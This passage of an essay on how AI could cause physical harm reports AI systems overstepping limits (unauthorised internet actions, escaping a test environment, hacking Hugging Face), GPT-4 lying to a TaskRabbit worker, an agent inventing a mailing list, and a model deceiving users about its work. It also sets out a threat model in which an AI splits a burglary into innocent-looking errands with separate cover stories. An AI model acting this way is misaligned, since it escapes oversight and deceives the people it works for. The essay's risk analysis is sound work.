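Other cases suggest that the problem is wider than one faulty test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). CBINEWS reports that the models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete an evaluation.

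CBINEWS also describes an attack in early July in which people deliberately used AI agents. The agents got into a government email system, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. They stole data and passwords, which could help someone cause physical damage later.

### Moving equipment in a laboratory

No one has reported that any of these agents moved a pump, a valve or a breaker, but AI models have done so in a laboratory. Townsend (2026) writes in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the consulting firm Booz Allen gave the models eight scenarios in an isolated copy of an industrial system, and they met every objective. They started from a foothold at the edge of the network and reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

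Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack without carrying it out. Three succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos considered leading models succeeded in 18 to 32 per cent, and the best American model that anyone can download succeeded in 5 per cent. Frenos did not name the models. It gave them fairly simple software to work with, and its co-founder thinks better tools might have raised the scores.

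Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to publish alarming results. A laboratory also has no night shift to notice problems, and probably less of the undocumented old equipment found in real plants. But the Booz Allen test covers the step missing from the break-ins. AI agents have entered real computers without permission, and they have moved equipment in a laboratory. An agent that did both at a real plant would combine abilities that separate systems have already shown.

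### What would make a failure larger

The failure of a single waterworks or power company is too small to be a physical catastrophe. Even a much bigger blackout than Ukraine's might not be one. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to about 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days. That was 20 times as many customers as in Ukraine, and for much longer. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold. A failure would probably have to cover most of a country and last for weeks to kill far more people than that.

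Software could cause a physical catastrophe by making many sites fail together. The FBI and EPA noticed that several of the waterworks attacked in July had similar networks, installed by outside contractors, so an attack that worked at one could work at others. If 1,000 plants each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten will fail and there is almost no chance that even 50 will. But if all the plants depend on one contractor's equipment and fail only when it does, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average is ten a year in both cases. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same AI models. For example, if copies of one AI system ran 1,000 waterworks, they could all make the same mistake on the same day.

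Repairs also have to take less time than supplies last. Imagine an attack that stops 100 waterworks, each with two days' water in its tower, in a region with ten repair crews. If a crew can restart a plant in two hours, the ten crews could restart

10 × 48 ÷ 2 = 240 plants

in two days, and no town would run dry. If the attack had broken the pumps and each repair took three days, every tower would be empty before the crews had finished a single plant, and the last ten towns would wait 30 days. The sum leaves out sleep, travel and spare parts, all of which would make things worse, and tankers of drinking water, which would help a good deal. It also assumes that the crews have fuel and working phones. They might not if the same attack had cut the power.

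Manual recovery depends on staff who know how to run the plant by hand. The town of Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater. If a plant there needed somebody at the controls day and night, each of them would have to work 84 hours a week, which they might manage for a week but could not keep up all winter. Larger utilities have more staff, but one reason to automate is to employ fewer people, and those who remain get less practice at manual operation. CISA (2026) said the July attacks had already forced some utilities to operate manually for sustained periods. The FBI and EPA advise all utilities to rehearse manual operation.

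An attacker who stayed in the network could also undo the repairs. Human hackers get tired or move on, while an AI agent could keep trying for as long as somebody, or the AI itself, paid for the computers. Defenders can use AI as well. One American project, funded by military research money, is training agents to protect waterworks during an attack.

These conditions could all occur together, but nobody has seen that happen, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the next. Some of the barriers are simple. Certain controllers have a physical key switch that, in the "run" position, prevents anyone from changing the controller's program over the network. An AI could not turn the key remotely, so it would need someone at the plant to do it.

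## How software acts through money and hired people

An AI that needed a key turned at a waterworks could try to pay someone to turn it. Hiring people is fairly new for software, but trading programs have rapidly spent their owners' money for decades, sometimes with disastrous results.

### Two trading accidents

On 6 May 2010, a large investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the share prices of 500 big American companies. The firm used a program that aimed each minute to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, concluded that this sale triggered the "flash crash".

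Under the 9 per cent rule, the program would sell little in a quiet market but more whenever trading volume rose, including when nervous traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. If volume went from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even if nobody wanted to keep the contracts. The program finished the whole sale in 20 minutes.

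FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in it for five seconds, buyers came back, and the price stabilised. The selling program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it kept running afterwards and sold the other 40,000. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

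By then the disruption had spread to ordinary shares, some of which traded for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, or about 9 per cent, but soon recovered much of that. There is no single figure for the losses, because whoever sold too cheaply lost what the buyer gained, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The program wasn't the only cause. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blames "no one culprit" and notes that bad news from Europe had made traders nervous all day.

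The brokerage Knight Capital had a worse accident on 1 August 2012, and no automatic pause stopped it. One of its programs was supposed to fill 212 small customer orders by splitting them up and sending the pieces to the market. Instead it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the function that counted the shares already traded, without checking whether the old code still worked afterward. When the new orders accidentally activated the old code, it kept trading because it could not detect that it had finished.

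Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. An internal system sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Managers saw a huge number of shares piling up as soon as trading began, but couldn't quickly tell where they were coming from. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code there as well. The case gives reason to doubt that people could switch off a dangerous AI as soon as they noticed it, since Knight's staff noticed the problem and at first made it worse.

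Both accidents caused financial harm. Neither program could have used its billions to hurt anyone physically, because one could only trade shares and the other could only sell a single kind of contract. Both followed fixed rules and were far less flexible than today's AI agents. Money can contribute to a physical catastrophe mainly by buying labour, equipment and access, such as a day's welding, a laboratory freezer or a visitor's pass. An AI that made a fortune by trading would still have to get the money out of the market and pay somebody who could carry out the task.

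### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety report published with the model in March 2023. The AI Incident Database reproduces the passage. GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

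ARC Evals' full transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that GPT-4 had a lot of help. The testers' prompt told the model to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the browser, typing and clicking as the model directed, and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

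The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and answered the worker's questions, and the worker soon opened the account. But when the model tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA. It planned to give the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced this plan with a line, written as if by the model, saying that its worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back and asked the worker only after that hint.

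The model came up with the lie itself, although the prompt had already given it the alias Mary Brown. The worker, who had put a laughing symbol next to the question, accepted the answer. The model added a 10 per cent tip, which brought the bill to about $31.50, and returned to the login page, where the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there, so the model never got past the login page.

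*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* says that very few people who repeat the story have read the transcript. That criticism is fair when people use the story as proof that an AI could hire people by itself in 2023, because ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at copying themselves and surviving without help. The story is better evidence about the worker, who noticed something odd, asked the right question and carried on after a three-sentence reply.

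### A story in the park and a missing parade

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention two other cases of AI bringing people together in the physical world. One is AI Village, an experiment in which four AI agents set out in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest, which organised the experiment, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that 23 people came to a park in San Francisco on 18 June.

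The agents did much of the work. They wrote the story, made slides and a sign-up form, publicised the event on Twitter and found someone to host it. They also wasted weeks, sending a total of eight emails to venues in 26 days. One agent made up a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents then spent four days searching for the list, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. On day 20 the organisers told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park. The organisers also provided someone to film the event.

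The host, Schiavo, volunteered the day before, after seeing a tweet from one of the agents. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of the evening, she says she did so mostly out of curiosity. The audience was largely people she knew and others interested in AI safety, one of whom had flown in from Texas. The agents tried one delivery site after another to send her a cheese pizza as thanks, but they had no credit card. By coincidence, a running group that had bought too many pizzas brought three cheese ones.

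These people knew that AI agents were asking for their help, and they helped without pay. But they came because a request from an AI was funny or interesting, and most of them only had to spend an evening in a park. Their help is weak evidence that strangers would help with anything difficult or suspicious.

In the other case, a much larger crowd filled O'Connell Street in Dublin on 31 October 2024 to see a Halloween parade that did not exist. People had read about it on a website called My Spirit Halloween or in posts that spread its listing. The police asked everyone to leave, and Euronews (2024) reports that the crowd stopped service on two tram lines for half an hour.

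Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the crowd to a language model, but this is doubtful. According to Irish America (2024), the site's owner told Wired that AI had done 10 or 20 per cent of the work, and told the BBC that a human writer had reused details of an earlier year's event. Futurism reports that he told a researcher the figure was at least 30 per cent. According to The European Correspondent's *Spooky season 2.0*, it is unclear whether the AI recycled old news by itself or a person asked it to write about a parade that had already happened.

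Search rankings and Facebook spread the listing, and real photographs of past parades made it convincing. Someone without AI could have done the same. Still, filling a chosen street with people took little effort, because few people are suspicious of an invitation to a free parade. The listing could not give the crowd any instructions beyond where to stand and when.

### Agents that can pay

Schiavo suggests giving Claude a prepaid credit card "just to see what happens". Companies now sell something similar. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI has opened its Dots agents to subscribers on a cheaper plan. Dots can send emails and buy things through the accounts their owners connect. According to Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also access people's emails, logins and calendars.

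*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This gives the company a reason to encourage its agents to spend. The article also says that a Dot working for the journalist Casey Newton drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped to fill in a document for an insurance broker. The Dot hadn't hired any of these people, but dealing with them is similar to dealing with a contractor.

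A Dot spends its owner's money in its owner's name, so it needs no false name. The AI Village agents could not open some accounts because they had no phone number or identity papers, but a Dot's owner has already passed those checks. The owner can read the bank statement, where a van would stand out but a $15 errand among fifty other payments might not. Owners who rely on the agent's own account of what it did are less protected. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned.

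### People for rent

RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical jobs. The Decoder reports that one of the first listings, from an AI called Symbient, offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it, and another offered $5 for photographs. Workers receive their pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

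Far more people have signed up than there is work for. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that researchers found only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers. A $40 job collecting something from a post office attracted 30 applicants but was still not done. On 20 February, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 open listings when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, or one listing for roughly every 1,800 people. The homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties" (jobs), but this figure seems to include every vacancy the site had ever offered, so a listing for 50 workers would count as 50.

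By July, 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own count, reported in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The number of listings had also grown. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined a snapshot from 31 May, nearly all of it from RentAHuman, and found 779 listings that offered a task. About 378 of them (48.5 per cent) asked for physical action. Of the listings from accounts that the site labelled as agents or bots, 75 per cent asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of those from human accounts. This difference is consistent with software hiring people for what it can't do itself.

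None of these figures counts completed, paid jobs. YeckehZaare studied what the listings asked for, not what workers did. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. That is four cents per user, and it may not have come from jobs. The site is good evidence that people will offer to work for AI, but not that AI gets much done through them. The agent also normally works for a company or a developer rather than for itself, as JURIST points out.

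### What a hired person can notice

A hired person can refuse a job, ask what it is for or call the police. A robot under an AI's control would do none of these things, which is probably the best reason for an AI with harmful aims to prefer robots.

Workers can only object to what they understand. Suppose an AI is planning to burgle a warehouse. Most people would refuse to do the whole job, so it pays one person to photograph the building for an insurance survey, another to rent a van, and a third to collect a parcel without knowing it contains a copied key. None of them has seen anything worth reporting. Human criminals also divide work like this, but an AI could write a separate cover story for every worker and keep dozens of conversations consistent.

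Splitting the job has a cost, because it brings in more people who might become suspicious. Say each worker has a 3 per cent chance of reporting the job, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26 per cent with ten workers, and

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78 per cent with fifty.

But one report might not achieve much. If someone tells the police that a stranger paid $40 for pictures of a loading bay, the police may have no reason to suspect a burglary. Only someone with several such reports would be able to see the connection. A site like RentAHuman could look for patterns in its own listings, but it might miss them if the AI spread the jobs over several sites.

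Someone also has to combine the separate tasks. In the burglary, that is the driver who takes the van and the key to the back door at night. The driver is much more likely than the others to guess what is going on, though a convincing order from a removal company might still fool them.

Payment and identity rules make it harder for an AI to hire anyone. GPT-4 could pay its worker only because the testers gave it a card, and the AI Village agents couldn't buy a pizza. Stablecoins weaken this protection, since a payer can send them without a bank. Identity checks on a hiring site don't help if they cover only the worker, who needs to know who is paying to decide whether to trust the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31 per cent of the task listings required proof of identity from the worker.

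Buying dangerous goods is harder than hiring someone to run an errand. Suppliers of laboratory chemicals often ask for a business address and an explanation of the order, and many companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence. An AI can invent a company on paper, but a person has to sign for the deliveries and may become suspicious.

The need for skilled work probably restores the most protection. Someone can hold up a sign without knowing why, but an engineer can't alter a pumping station properly without understanding what the change will do. Professionals also have a licence or a career to lose. An engineer asked by a stranger to disable a pressure valve would want a better explanation than the TaskRabbit worker got. A good explanation might still work, because laboratories study dangerous viruses for legitimate reasons and engineers sometimes disable valves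 for maintenance. An AI could instead coach unskilled people over their phones, but they would probably do worse work and have more accidents.

People are also slower than software. Knight's program made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, while GPT-4 waited eight minutes for its worker to agree to look at a CAPTCHA, and the delay is probably why the puzzle expired. A plan that required a hundred errands would be delayed by people sleeping, answering late and sometimes not doing the errand at all. The AI could wait, but a bank or a supplier would then have weeks instead of minutes to ask what the orders were for.
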